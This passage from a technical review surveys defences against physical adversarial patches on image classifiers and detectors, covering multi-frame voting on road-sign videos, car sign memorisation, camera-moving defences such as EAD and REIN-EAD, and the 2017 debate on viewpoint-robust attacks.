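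$$P(\text{vote wrong}) \;\le\; 2e^{-L(2p-1)^2/2}$$

The vote is better than one frame if this bound is below $1-p$, which means

$$L > \frac{2\,[\ln 2 - \ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

For $p = 0.9$ this gives 10 frames, and for $p = 0.6$ it gives 81, or 2.7 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With $p = 0.9$, a vote over three independent frames is already right 97.2% of the time.

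Independence of errors is a strong assumption for frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart, with the same stickers in each. Every defence that combines views raises the question of how strongly errors in different views are correlated.

### Results on traffic signs

Kaur and colleagues put black and white stickers on stop, yield and 35 mph speed-limit signs. They positioned the stickers with RP2, an attack that optimises its pattern over varied viewing conditions.

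They filmed each sign in daylight with a smartphone, starting about 15 metres away and moving closer over about 12 seconds. The classifier, a small network for US road signs, correctly identified the attacked stop sign in only 1.6% of frames and the attacked speed-limit sign in 0.5%.

The table shows how often the detector correctly judged whether a sign had been attacked, depending on how many past frames it used.

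| Sign | One frame | 10 past frames | 30 past frames | All past frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, clean | 87.4% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Speed limit, clean | 85.4% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Yield, clean | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, attacked | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Speed limit, attacked | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Yield, attacked | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

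Voting mostly reduced false alarms, because VisionGuard already caught most attacks from one frame. Detection had more room to improve with a second classifier, trained on German signs, where using all the frames raised detection of attacked stop signs from 77.2% to 97.2%.

The attacked yield sign is the exception, because using every frame lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.3%. According to the formula, about 11 independent frames should be enough to raise it. This may be because 86.3% is an average over several videos. If the detector is wrong in most frames of one video, voting makes it wrong almost throughout that video. Kaur and colleagues saw a larger drop when they replaced VisionGuard with a detector designed for digital noise. It detected the attack on the speed-limit sign in 34.0% of single frames, but only 11.2% when it used all the frames.

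Voting on the classifier's labels would have failed on these videos, because the stickers fooled the classifier in nearly every frame. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) raises this objection to consistency checks in general, since its attack on traffic signs succeeds in most frames as the camera approaches the sign. VisionGuard\* avoids the problem by voting on whether each frame reacts suspiciously to brightening. Stickers made to withstand brightening as well might defeat it, but the stickers in these videos targeted only the classifier. Kaur and colleagues tested VisionGuard on Brown and colleagues' toaster patch only in single images, so it is unknown whether voting helps against that patch.

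### Noticing a patch enter the view

A patch that appears partway through a video may suddenly change what the system detects. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes a defence called ADAV that uses this change. ADAV protects object detectors, not classifiers, against patches that make the detector miss most or all of the objects in a scene.

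ADAV compares the detector's raw output for the current frame, $F(x_t)$, with a stored output $R$ from half a second earlier. It suspects a patch if the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold $k$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\lVert F(x_t) - R \rVert^2 > k$$

where $N$ is the number of values in the output. Between two clean frames the difference averaged 25.5, and when a patch had entered the view it averaged 46.9.

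If the difference is too large, ADAV computes how much each pixel contributed to it. It adds up these contributions in overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels, covers the squares that stand out from the rest of the image, and runs the detector again. The cleaned output goes into a queue and serves as the reference half a second later. If the difference is small, ADAV skips these steps and stores the original output.

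Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos, each with and without a digitally added patch. The patch appeared between one and ten seconds into the video, then moved around and changed size. ADAV flagged 95% of frames with a large patch but only 52% of those with a smaller patch. The patch lowered the detector's average precision from 0.46 to 0.22, and ADAV raised it to 0.36, compared with 0.30 for *Local Gradients Smoothing*. On clean video, ADAV ran at 56 frames per second, close to the undefended detector's 63. Under attack it ran at 20, slower than the 30 frames per second the dashcams record.

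The comparison works only if the reference is clean, and ADAV assumes that the first half second of video is clean. If the patch is in view when the camera starts, objects are missing from both outputs, so the difference is small and ADAV raises no alarm. It then stores the corrupted output as a clean reference for later frames, and the error can continue for as long as the patch stays in view. Mu suggests cleaning the first half second with another defence, such as *Local Gradients Smoothing*, but that defence's mistakes would then affect ADAV too.

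A patch that grows gradually could cause similar trouble. On a road, a sign and any patch on it look larger as the car approaches, and ADAV misses nearly half of the frames with small patches. Each missed frame then becomes a corrupted reference for a later one. Comparing with earlier frames is also harder for a classifier that reads a single sign, because a sticker comes into view together with the sign, so there may never be an earlier clean reading.

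Other checks don't need a clean earlier frame. *AD²* (2026) trains a network to detect inconsistencies between a car's left, centre and right cameras and between successive moments. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares different networks' outputs for the same scene. In its road test, a printed stop sign optimised only against the object detector fooled it at 25 and 20 metres, but a network that outlines objects still detected the sign, and the disagreement revealed the attack.

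### What commercial cars remember

Cars on the market already carry decisions from one frame to the next. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, printed the patterns, and drove past the attacked signs.

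They tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, with three runs each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred to other models.

Part of the reason may be a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

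To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and memorise it. To make a false sign appear, one success is enough. Let $d$ be the distance over which the sign is detectable, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains $m = d/(vt)$ opportunities. If $h_j$ and $a_j$ are the chances of hiding and faking a sign at opportunity $j$, Wang and colleagues estimate the overall success rates as

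$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-a_j)$$

With five opportunities and a 50% chance at each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking succeeds 96.9% of the time. These figures are correct only if the opportunities are independent. If an attack tends to work throughout an approach or not at all, the gap between the two success rates is smaller.

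The same estimate changes how effective published attacks look. A version of RP2 for object detectors hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%. The estimated success rates of another attack method against models the attacker had not trained on were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

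Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed in the road test. The two successful attacks fooled a car that did memorise stop signs, and the one car without this memory resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues also drove at only 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, instead of less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it had many more chances to detect each sign than it would on a normal road.

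If a car remembers each sign it detects, patches that hide signs become easier to defend against, because the defence only has to restore the detection once. False signs become harder to defend against, because the defence has to block every appearance. A majority vote across frames would treat the two attacks more evenly, but the car may take longer to recognise a real sign.

Patches that make a classifier confuse one sign with another fall between these cases. If a car keeps its first reading of a sign, the attack has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work at close range, just before the car passes. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

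## Moving the camera to gather evidence

Embodied Active Defense (EAD), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, moves the camera, whereas the video defences compare whatever frames it records. If a sticker spoils the view from the front, the system can look from the side. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave EAD a new training method in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* and called the result REIN-EAD.

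Both groups object that passive defences judge each image in isolation and depend on guesses about the attacker. People notice that a sticker doesn't belong on an object even when it fools a network from individual viewpoints. An object's identity doesn't change with the viewpoint, so a system that combines several views should be able to outweigh a misleading one. *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a 2025 survey, likewise presents EAD as the active alternative to passive patch defences.

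The complaint about guesswork applies more to PatchZero, which has to recognise a patch before it can remove it, than to PatchCleanser, which assumes only a limit on the size and number of patches.

### From one view to the next

EAD consists of two neural networks. The perception model predicts the label, and the policy model moves the camera. They take turns as follows.

1. The camera is in state $s_t = (h_t, v_t)$, where $h_t$ is its horizontal angle around the object (yaw) and $v_t$ its vertical angle (pitch). It records an image $o_t$, which may contain a patch.
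2. The perception model combines this image with the belief $b_{t-1}$, a set of numbers that summarises the earlier images. It outputs a prediction and an updated belief, $(\hat y_t, b_t) = f(o_t, b_{t-1})$.
3. The policy model takes $b_t$ as input and outputs a rotation $a_t = (\Delta h, \Delta v)$.
4. The camera moves to $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$, and the cycle starts again.

The system's answer is its prediction after the last step. EAD takes four steps in face recognition and REIN-EAD takes up to 16. Neither method locates or removes patches, and both run the same cycle whether or not there has been an attack.

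In the face-recognition version, a standard network converts each image of 112 by 112 pixels into an embedding of 512 numbers. A transformer combines the embeddings of all the images so far into one and also outputs the next rotation. The system decides that two pictures show the same person if the similarity of their embeddings, on a scale from −1 to 1, is above a threshold, which is 0.19 for REIN-EAD. In Yang and colleagues' examples, adversarial glasses push the first similarity score to the wrong side of the threshold, and later views gradually bring it back.

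### Training the two models

The policy model has no labeled correct camera movements to learn from. A movement is good only if the next image improves the prediction, so the policy model needs feedback from the perception model. When Wu and colleagues trained both models from scratch, the untrained perception model gave useless feedback and the policy model learned irrational movements. They therefore train the perception model first, on images taken at random angles, and then train the two models together.

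In EAD's second phase, training works backwards from the loss to calculate how a small change in the camera's angle would change the next image, then the prediction, and then the loss. It uses the result to adjust the policy's weights directly. This requires the image to be a differentiable function of the camera angle, so Wu and colleagues train in EG3D, a neural network that generates consistent pictures of a face or car from any requested angle. They update the weights after every second step, so each update accounts for only one movement.

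Yang and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Physical cameras and most simulators provide no such derivatives, and a policy that looks one move ahead tends to return to viewpoints it has already tried. REIN-EAD uses reinforcement learning instead, in which the policy tries movements and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. With $L$ for the prediction loss, the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = L(\hat y_{t-1}, y) - \gamma\, L(\hat y_t, y)$$

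The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.95, gives later rewards less weight. When the discounted rewards over $H$ steps are added up, all the intermediate losses cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t = L(\hat y_0, y) - \gamma^{H} L(\hat y_H, y)$$

The first term is fixed before the camera moves, so only the final loss matters. Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 2.5 and then to 0.1. The first move gets a reward of −0.375 and the second 2.405, for a discounted total of 1.91. The policy can therefore learn to move through a worse view to reach a better one, while still getting feedback at every step. The learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), keeps training stable by limiting how far each update can change the policy.

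The reward uses the true label, which is available only during training. After training, the policy has to choose movements from the belief alone, and a patch may already have distorted that belief.

### What the training patches assume

Wu and colleagues train EAD on patches whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so that it will work against attacks they have not anticipated. They call this strategy assumption-free, reasoning that an unlimited number of random patches would eventually include every possible adversarial patch.

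That is true only in the limit of infinitely many random patches. A patch covering 10% of a 112 by 112 image has about 3,760 values. The chance that a random patch comes within 0.1 of a given adversarial patch at every value is at most $0.2^{3760}$, or about 1 in $10^{2600}$, so a close match is extremely unlikely in the 100 epochs for which EAD trains. Nearly all random patches also look like coloured television static, so they don't cover the variety of patterns that an attacker might produce.

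The results support a simpler explanation, which is more favourable to moving the camera. Wu and colleagues also trained EAD without any patches. 3DAdv, a strong attack that optimises adversarial glasses over many camera angles, then succeeded in 11.3% of attempts to impersonate another person, compared with 7.2% when the training included random patches. Against an attack optimised for one view, the version trained without patches did slightly better, with the attack succeeding 3.1% of the time rather than 4.1%. Most of EAD's resistance to these attacks therefore doesn't come from the training patches. Rao and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that training with random patches was nearly useless for a classifier of single images.

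EAD still assumes something about the patch's mask, though not about its pattern. For faces, it trains on patches that cover 10% of the image and sit where glasses would.

REIN-EAD assumes more about the attacker. Before training, Yang and colleagues compute a set of adversarial patches by repeatedly following the gradient that raises the loss of the system's own image network. This took about 20 minutes on eight graphics cards for some 50,000 training images. They call the method adversary-agnostic because the patches are supposed to capture features that many attacks share. However, it relies on an assumed patch size and a particular kind of attack, optimised by gradient steps against a known network. In the experiments with 3D objects, it optimises each patch for a single view, with the same step size and number of steps as the adversarial training of DOA, the defence that trains on optimised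 rectangles. The results tables mark DOA, but not REIN-EAD, as using adversarial training. The main difference in their training patches is that REIN-EAD's stay fixed, whereas DOA computes new ones against the current weights.

The quality of the precomputed patches also affects the result. When the precomputed patches were made in a single gradient step, 3DAdv succeeded in 13.2% of impersonation attempts, about the same as the 12.8% before Yang and colleagues added any. With patches optimised over many steps, the rate fell to 7.4%. This suggests that REIN-EAD relies on more than information from the scene, because otherwise it should matter little how closely the training patches imitate a real attack.

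### Information and correct answers

Robotics researchers have long chosen camera positions by how much they expect to learn from them. Traditional methods for finding the next best view minimise entropy or maximise expected information gain (Yi, 2026, *Viewpoint Matters*). Wu and colleagues argue that EAD learns to do the same.

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a model gives label $k$ the probability $q_k$, the entropy of its prediction is $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when all labels are equally likely. Let $H(y \mid b_{t-1})$ be the average uncertainty about the true label $y$ for someone who knows the belief $b_{t-1}$. The information that a new image adds is the drop in this uncertainty:

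$$I(o_t; y \mid b_{t-1}) = H(y \mid b_{t-1}) - H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)$$

These quantities depend on the true probabilities $p$, which nobody knows. Training instead minimises the average loss under the model's probabilities $q$, and the two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t)\big] = H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t) + D$$

Here $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$. It is never negative, so the loss is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. With unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful model, $D$ would shrink to zero, and the movement with the lowest expected loss would reveal the most about the label. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this result for InfoNCE, a loss that trains a model to pick the right label out of a batch. Their face-recognition experiments use the ordinary classification loss, so the equation above applies to them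 directly.

The argument has little bearing on patches, because a patch mainly affects $D$. In the toaster photograph of Brown and colleagues, the banana is still in plain view, so an ideal observer has almost no uncertainty about it, but the network's probabilities are wrong. The theorem removes this error by assuming a perfect model, but an attacker searches for images on which the model is far from perfect. How well EAD handles patches depends on how well its training carries over to new ones, which has to be measured in experiments.

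Lower entropy doesn't make an answer correct either. Suppose a picture shows a banana and the only labels are "toaster" and "banana". A model that gives "toaster" 99% has an entropy of 0.06 and a loss of 4.6. A model that gives "banana" 60% has an entropy of 0.67 and a loss of 0.5. The first prediction is much better by entropy, although it is wrong. Both papers say that patches cause abnormally high uncertainty, but the toaster sticker produced a wrong label with 99% confidence.

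Yang and colleagues saw this problem in their tests. They trained one version of REIN-EAD with a reward for reducing the entropy of its predictions, whether or not they matched the true label. They warn that this reward may encourage "confident yet incorrect predictions". The 3DAdv attack succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against this version, compared with 7.4% against the version rewarded for reducing the loss.

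The final system still uses the entropy term, which penalizes uncertain predictions. The stated training objective adds this term to the loss, and the perception model trains on both. The reward for camera movements contains only the loss, so the proof that the reward matches the objective applies only to the loss.

### Planning several moves ahead

A policy that always chooses the most informative next move can miss a better sequence of moves. For example, if two jars differ only in the label on the back, a quarter turn from the front gives no information about which jar is in view. A policy that evaluates only the next move therefore has no basis for choosing that turn, even though a second quarter turn would identify the jar.

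Yang and colleagues state this advantage as a theorem. Let $\pi^g$ be the policy that maximises the information gained at each step, and $\pi^*$ the one that maximises the total over all steps. Writing $\Delta H$ for the total reduction in uncertainty, they prove that

$$\Delta H_{\pi^*} \ge \Delta H_{\pi^g}$$

The proof assumes that updating the belief loses no information, so the old belief and the new image could be reconstructed exactly from the updated belief. A real system loses information. REIN-EAD reduces each face image from 37,632 pixel values to a 512-number embedding, and different images can end up with nearly the same embedding. Yang and colleagues also give information lost in the update as one reason long-range planning is better, but their assumption rules out this loss.

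The inequality holds without the assumption, because $\pi^*$ by definition has the largest total reduction of any policy, including $\pi^g$. The theorem therefore can't show that REIN-EAD is better than EAD, because it compares two ideal policies, and PPO may find a policy that is far from the best. It also doesn't establish the size of the advantage, which could be zero.

### Results for face recognition

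The researchers used EG3D to convert faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into 3D models. They measured clean accuracy on 2,000 pairs of pictures and ran each attack on 100 pairs. The attacker wears glasses with an adversarial pattern that covers 8% of the image. An impersonation attack succeeds if the system mistakes the wearer for a specific other person, and a dodging attack succeeds if the system fails to recognise the wearer.

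The table shows success rates for two attacks. EOT optimises the patch over two-dimensional transformations of the image, while 3DAdv optimises it over viewpoint changes of up to 15 degrees, which makes the patch view-robust. Both attacks use the weights of the face-recognition network but not the policy that moves the camera. With no defence, they succeeded at least 89% of the time.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Impersonation, EOT | Impersonation, 3DAdv | Dodging, EOT | Dodging, 3DAdv |
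|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchZero, trained on noise | 87.6% | 5.2% | 45.8% | 8.0% | 57.1% |
| PatchZero, trained on EOT patches | 85.9% | 3.2% | 27.3% | 6.3% | 20.4% |
| DOA | 79.6% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 67.4% | 95.5% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| REIN-EAD | 89.0% | 1.1% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 13.5% |

Moving the camera helps most against the attacks that a learned patch detector handles worst. PatchZero, when trained on EOT patches, stops nearly all EOT attacks. It fails much more often against 3DAdv, whose patterns come from an image generator and look less like noise. EAD, which moves the camera, resists both attacks without having been trained on either kind of patch.

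EAD's clean accuracy is also higher than the undefended network's 88.9%. More images help with ordinary mistakes too, and random camera movements raised clean accuracy just as much. The comparison is therefore between systems that use several images and systems that use only one.

DOA's very poor results may be due to its training here, which used much weaker patches than the test did. The training patches took ten gradient steps of 2/255 each, so no pixel could move more than 8% of the full range from its starting value. The EOT attack in the test took 150 steps of 1.5/255.

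EAD and REIN-EAD performed about equally well. Each attack was tested on only 100 pairs of faces, so a difference of two percentage points is two pairs. Planning over 16 steps and training on precomputed patches brought no clear benefit against these attacks. Yang and colleagues report benefits mainly against attacks designed with the defence in mind.

Patch size matters more than the claim of generality suggests. Although the training patches had covered 10% of the image, 3DAdv's success rate in dodging rose to 34.8% against EAD and 34.0% against REIN-EAD when the glasses covered 12% instead of 8%. The same attack succeeded 30.6% of the time against PatchZero trained on EOT patches. In impersonation, where the attack has to produce one particular identity, the rates against EAD and REIN-EAD rose only to 10.4% and 15.8%.

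### Results for 3D objects

For object classification, Yang and colleagues used OmniObject3D, a collection of scans of real objects such as toys and fruit. They trained REIN-EAD on 4,409 objects in 176 classes and tested it on another 1,192. They rendered the views with a standard graphics program, so they could not use EAD's training method, which needs derivatives of the image with respect to the camera angle.

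The patch is part of the object's surface, at the centre of the front, and covers 20% of the object's bounding box in the front view. The single-view attack optimises the patch for one camera angle. EOT adds shifts, rotations and reflections of the flat image. MeshAdv, the most demanding of the three, optimises the patch over the camera's whole range of angles. All the defences in the table trained on optimised patches of the same size, except PAD, which uses general signs that a region doesn't belong in the image.

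| Defence | Clean accuracy | Single-view attack | EOT | MeshAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 100% | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| PAD | 87.2% | 25.3% | 27.1% | 29.5% |
| *Segment and Complete* | 88.0% | 10.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| DOA | 87.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| PatchZero | 88.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| REIN-EAD | 88.9% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

REIN-EAD has the lowest attack success rates, but the rates for the best defences that work from one image are only slightly higher. It beats PatchZero by 1.2 percentage points against EOT and by 3.2 points against MeshAdv. With about a thousand objects, the smaller difference could be chance, but the larger one is less likely to be. Yang and colleagues report a 95% reduction in attack success across their tasks, apparently compared with an undefended system. By that measure, PatchZero achieves reductions of 92% to 95% in this table.

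DOA also does far better here than on faces. Its training used patches optimized over 30 steps of 8/255, enough to move a pixel across nearly the whole range. This is consistent with the suspicion that weak training patches limited its performance in the face experiment.

Extra views did not help REIN-EAD in two cases. When a patch covered the face of a green doll, the system labeled the doll "broccoli" at every step. The face was the doll's distinguishing feature, and views from other angles did not make up for losing it. The system was also undecided about a partly eaten apple with a patch on it, apparently because the bite had already made the apple's shape unusual.

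### Vehicles and camouflage

The strongest evidence that an active defence needn't recognise a patch comes from object detection. Yang and colleagues put patches on the sides of vehicles in CARLA, a driving simulator, to make a detector miss the vehicles. The patches covered 25% of the rectangle around each vehicle. One attack, AdvCaT, makes a camouflage pattern from colours in the surroundings.

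| Defence | Average precision, clean | EOT | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| PatchZero, trained on EOT patches | 80.9% | 76.1% | 40.5% |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

PatchZero removes the noisy EOT patches but misses the camouflage almost entirely. REIN-EAD performs about as well against either kind of patch as it does without an attack. It also handles patches shaped like stars, diamonds and ellipses after training only on rectangles. The test used the same 41 vehicle models as training, in different places, so it doesn't show how well REIN-EAD would do with an unfamiliar vehicle.

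Wu and colleagues gave EAD a harder test, training it on generated pictures of single cars and testing it on CARLA street scenes with patches on roadside billboards. Across 360 scenes, three attacks lowered average precision from 46.6% to 30.6–34.2%. EAD raised it to 39.3–39.5%, and *Local Gradients Smoothing* to 36.4–37.8%. EAD recovered about half of the lost precision, far less than REIN-EAD did on vehicles it had seen in training. The detectors, patches and scenes all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the newer training method.

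### Camera limits and cost

The permitted camera angles affect what these experiments measure. In face recognition, both systems may turn the camera by about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. Yang and colleagues set such limits to stop the policy from "cheating" by moving the camera until the patch is out of sight. The glasses that carry the patch therefore stay visible, and the system has to outweigh the patch's effect instead of avoiding the patch. But the camera can still turn about five degrees further to the side than the range for which 3DAdv optimises its patches.

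The limits are much looser for 3D objects. The camera may move 90 degrees to either side and up to a position directly overhead, from where a patch on the front of an object would often be hidden or very slanted. For vehicles in CARLA, it may move 60 degrees to either side. Moving away from a patch is a good defence for a robot that can walk around an object, but a camera at a passport gate has less room to move, so its limits would be closer to those for face recognition.

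For faces, REIN-EAD takes a modest 11.5 milliseconds per image on one graphics card, including 0.18 for the policy model, compared with 11.9 for PatchZero. But this figure appears to cover a single view, since the image network alone takes 8.1 milliseconds, the same as DOA's one pass through a network of the same design. Sixteen views would then take about 184 milliseconds, plus the time to move the camera. Moving the camera takes no time in a simulator but could easily be the largest part of the delay in practice. Training took 175 hours of graphics-card time for EAD and 188 for REIN-EAD, compared with 104 for PatchZero and 376 for DOA.

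All the results for both systems come from simulators, in which the camera always reaches exactly the requested angle, its distance never changes, and the pictures have no motion blur. EG3D reconstructed each face from a single photograph and generated the side views, which may differ from the person's actual appearance. The average similarity between a reconstructed face and the original photograph was 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1, well above the threshold for a match but far from identical.

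Not all newer work on robots follows this approach. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a robot arm's control model by editing its camera images. It tries several local edits on each suspicious region, keeps the one that best draws the model's attention away from the region, and checks it again as the arm moves. The arm moves only to do its job, so this is a passive defence in Wu and colleagues' terms. In simulated tasks, one patch attack reduced the robot's success rate to zero. Without additional training, *RECLAIM* raised it to 52.9%, compared with 40.8% for a faster version of PAD.

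## Does another view give independent evidence?

Defences that combine several images need the patch to fail in at least some of them. This happens when the patch works only from a narrow range of positions and the camera moves outside that range. But if the patch works from every position the camera can reach, it causes the same error in every image, and extra images may only make the system more confident in that error. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about which kind of patch is closer to a real attack.

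### The 2017 exchange

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that adversarial road signs are a minor worry because the camera moves. An attacker computes a disturbance for one arrangement of pixels, and the arrangement changes as a car approaches. The car might misread the sign at one distance but would read it correctly at others, so a rolling majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

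In one experiment, researchers altered photographs of 100 stop signs so that YOLO, an object detector, would miss them. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them again. At half a metre, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective of three attacks. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. But the detector missed nearly three quarters of the signs at that distance even without an attack, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent.

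Distance weakened some attacks but strengthened another, which used signs altered with coarser patterns to fool a traffic-sign classifier. The detector found these signs 70% as often as unaltered signs at half a metre, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seems to work best at a particular distance.

Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. In one run, the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the others. They barely tested changes in camera angle. All their attacks targeted a single view, so the results apply to attackers who have not prepared for movement. They asked whether anyone could make an attack that works under most viewing conditions.

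OpenAI responded the following week in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) with images that fooled a classifier at many scales and angles. It agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, since enlarging one by 0.2% could undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to make 1,000 adversarial images designed to withstand such changes. They tested each under 1,000 random transformations, and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time.

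They also optimised 200 surface patterns for virtual 3D objects. When each object was pictured in 100 random poses, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 83.4% of pictures and the correct one in 1.1%. Their research group, labsix, announced the printed versions in October 2017 in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects*. The classifier labelled the printed turtle correctly in only 2 of 100 photographs, so a vote over those photographs would almost never identify it.

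This refutes the general claim that changes of viewpoint defeat adversarial objects, but the attacker controlled the object's whole surface, not just a patch on it. The target was also a classifier, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a larger scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this second point in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which showed that ordinary detectors still found another group's stop signs, even though those signs had fooled a classifier on cropped pictures.

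Two months later, three of the same four researchers made signs that did fool detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, took frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs and changed the sign's pattern to lower the detector's average score over all of them. When they digitally inserted three of these patterns into videos, the detector found the sign in 12 of 260 frames. When they printed the patterns and drove past, the detector found the sign in 285 of 595 frames, or 48%, compared with 61% for a smaller, unaltered sign nearby.

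The printed signs also show how frames from one drive can fail together. When the signs were in front of trees, the detector found the unaltered sign in 29 of 35 frames, but it found the brighter print of the most heavily altered sign in only 1 of 35. When that brighter print was against the sky, the detector found it in 22 of 24 close-range frames. The background changes little during an approach, so it can help or hinder the attack in most of the frames.

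The patterns covered the whole sign. When Lu and colleagues restricted them to a small region, the attack worked only occasionally, on distant signs. But within a year, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported that stickers fooled YOLO in 63.5% of outdoor video frames, and a poster covering the sign fooled it in 72.5%. The poster fooled another detector, Faster R-CNN, in 40.2% of outdoor frames.

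### What a majority vote can do

Let $p$ be the chance that a patch fools the classifier in one view. With five views, the attacker wins a majority vote by fooling at least three. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of this is

$$V(p) = 10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For $p = 0.3$ the three terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so voting lowers the attacker's chance of success from 30% to about 16%. For $p = 0.8$ they are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so voting raises it from 80% to about 94%. Voting helps the defender only when $p$ is below 50%. If the five frames were independent, the vote would fail 74% of the time at the 63.5% measured for stickers and 32% of the time at the 40.2% measured for the poster.

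The formula assumes that every fooled view votes for the same wrong label. If the wrong labels differ, the correct label can win with only two votes out of five. This helps against a patch that causes varying errors, but not against one that produces the same wrong label each time.

Independence matters as much as the success rate. If a patch always fools either all five views or none, the vote fails with probability $p$, exactly like a single view. For an intermediate case, suppose that all the views share one outcome with probability $\lambda$ and are independent otherwise. The attacker's chance is then

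$$\lambda p + (1-\lambda)\,V(p)$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, it is 23%. Adding more views can never bring it below $\lambda p$, or 15%.

Voting can help the attacker even when the average success rate is below 50%. Suppose three in eight patches fool the classifier in 80% of views and the rest never do. The average is 30%, as before, but the vote fails for 94% of the effective patches and therefore for 35% of all patches. A defender who knows only the average rate cannot tell whether voting will reduce it to 16% or raise it to 35%.

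Voting over fragments of one image is safer in this respect than voting over separate photographs. The size of a patch limits how many fragments it can touch, but the same patch can appear in every photograph.

### How well a patch carries over to other viewpoints

*Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of a patch's effect remains when the viewpoint changes. The researchers used a patch that hides people from a detector. They placed it digitally on people filmed by one of several cameras in a public space, then calculated how it would appear in the other cameras' images.

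In one group of cameras, the patch reduced the number of people detected by 94% in the reference view and by 84%, 48% and 47% in the others. In a second group, it reduced detections by 78% in the reference view, 58% in another and only 9% in a third. The protection each camera gave varied greatly. A system that paired the first group's reference camera with the one that had the 84% reduction would gain little from the second camera.

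Tarchoun and colleagues also photographed 18 people from seven angles to isolate the effect of the angle. Without a patch, the detector found everyone. With the patch, it found 39% from the front, 75% from 60 degrees to one side and 93% from 60 degrees to the other. Adding one of the side views to the patch's training did not help the attacker in that view, where detection rose from 92% to 100%. But training on two angles is much weaker than EOT over a continuous range of angles, so we can infer little from these results about a patch optimized to work across views.

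Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, optimised patches with EOT, printed them and attached them to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each scene. Each patch was meant to produce one particular wrong label. The patches succeeded in 45.3% of photographs overall, but the rate depended strongly on the camera's position.

| Distance | Angle below 15° | 15° to 45° | Above 45° |
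|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 metres | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

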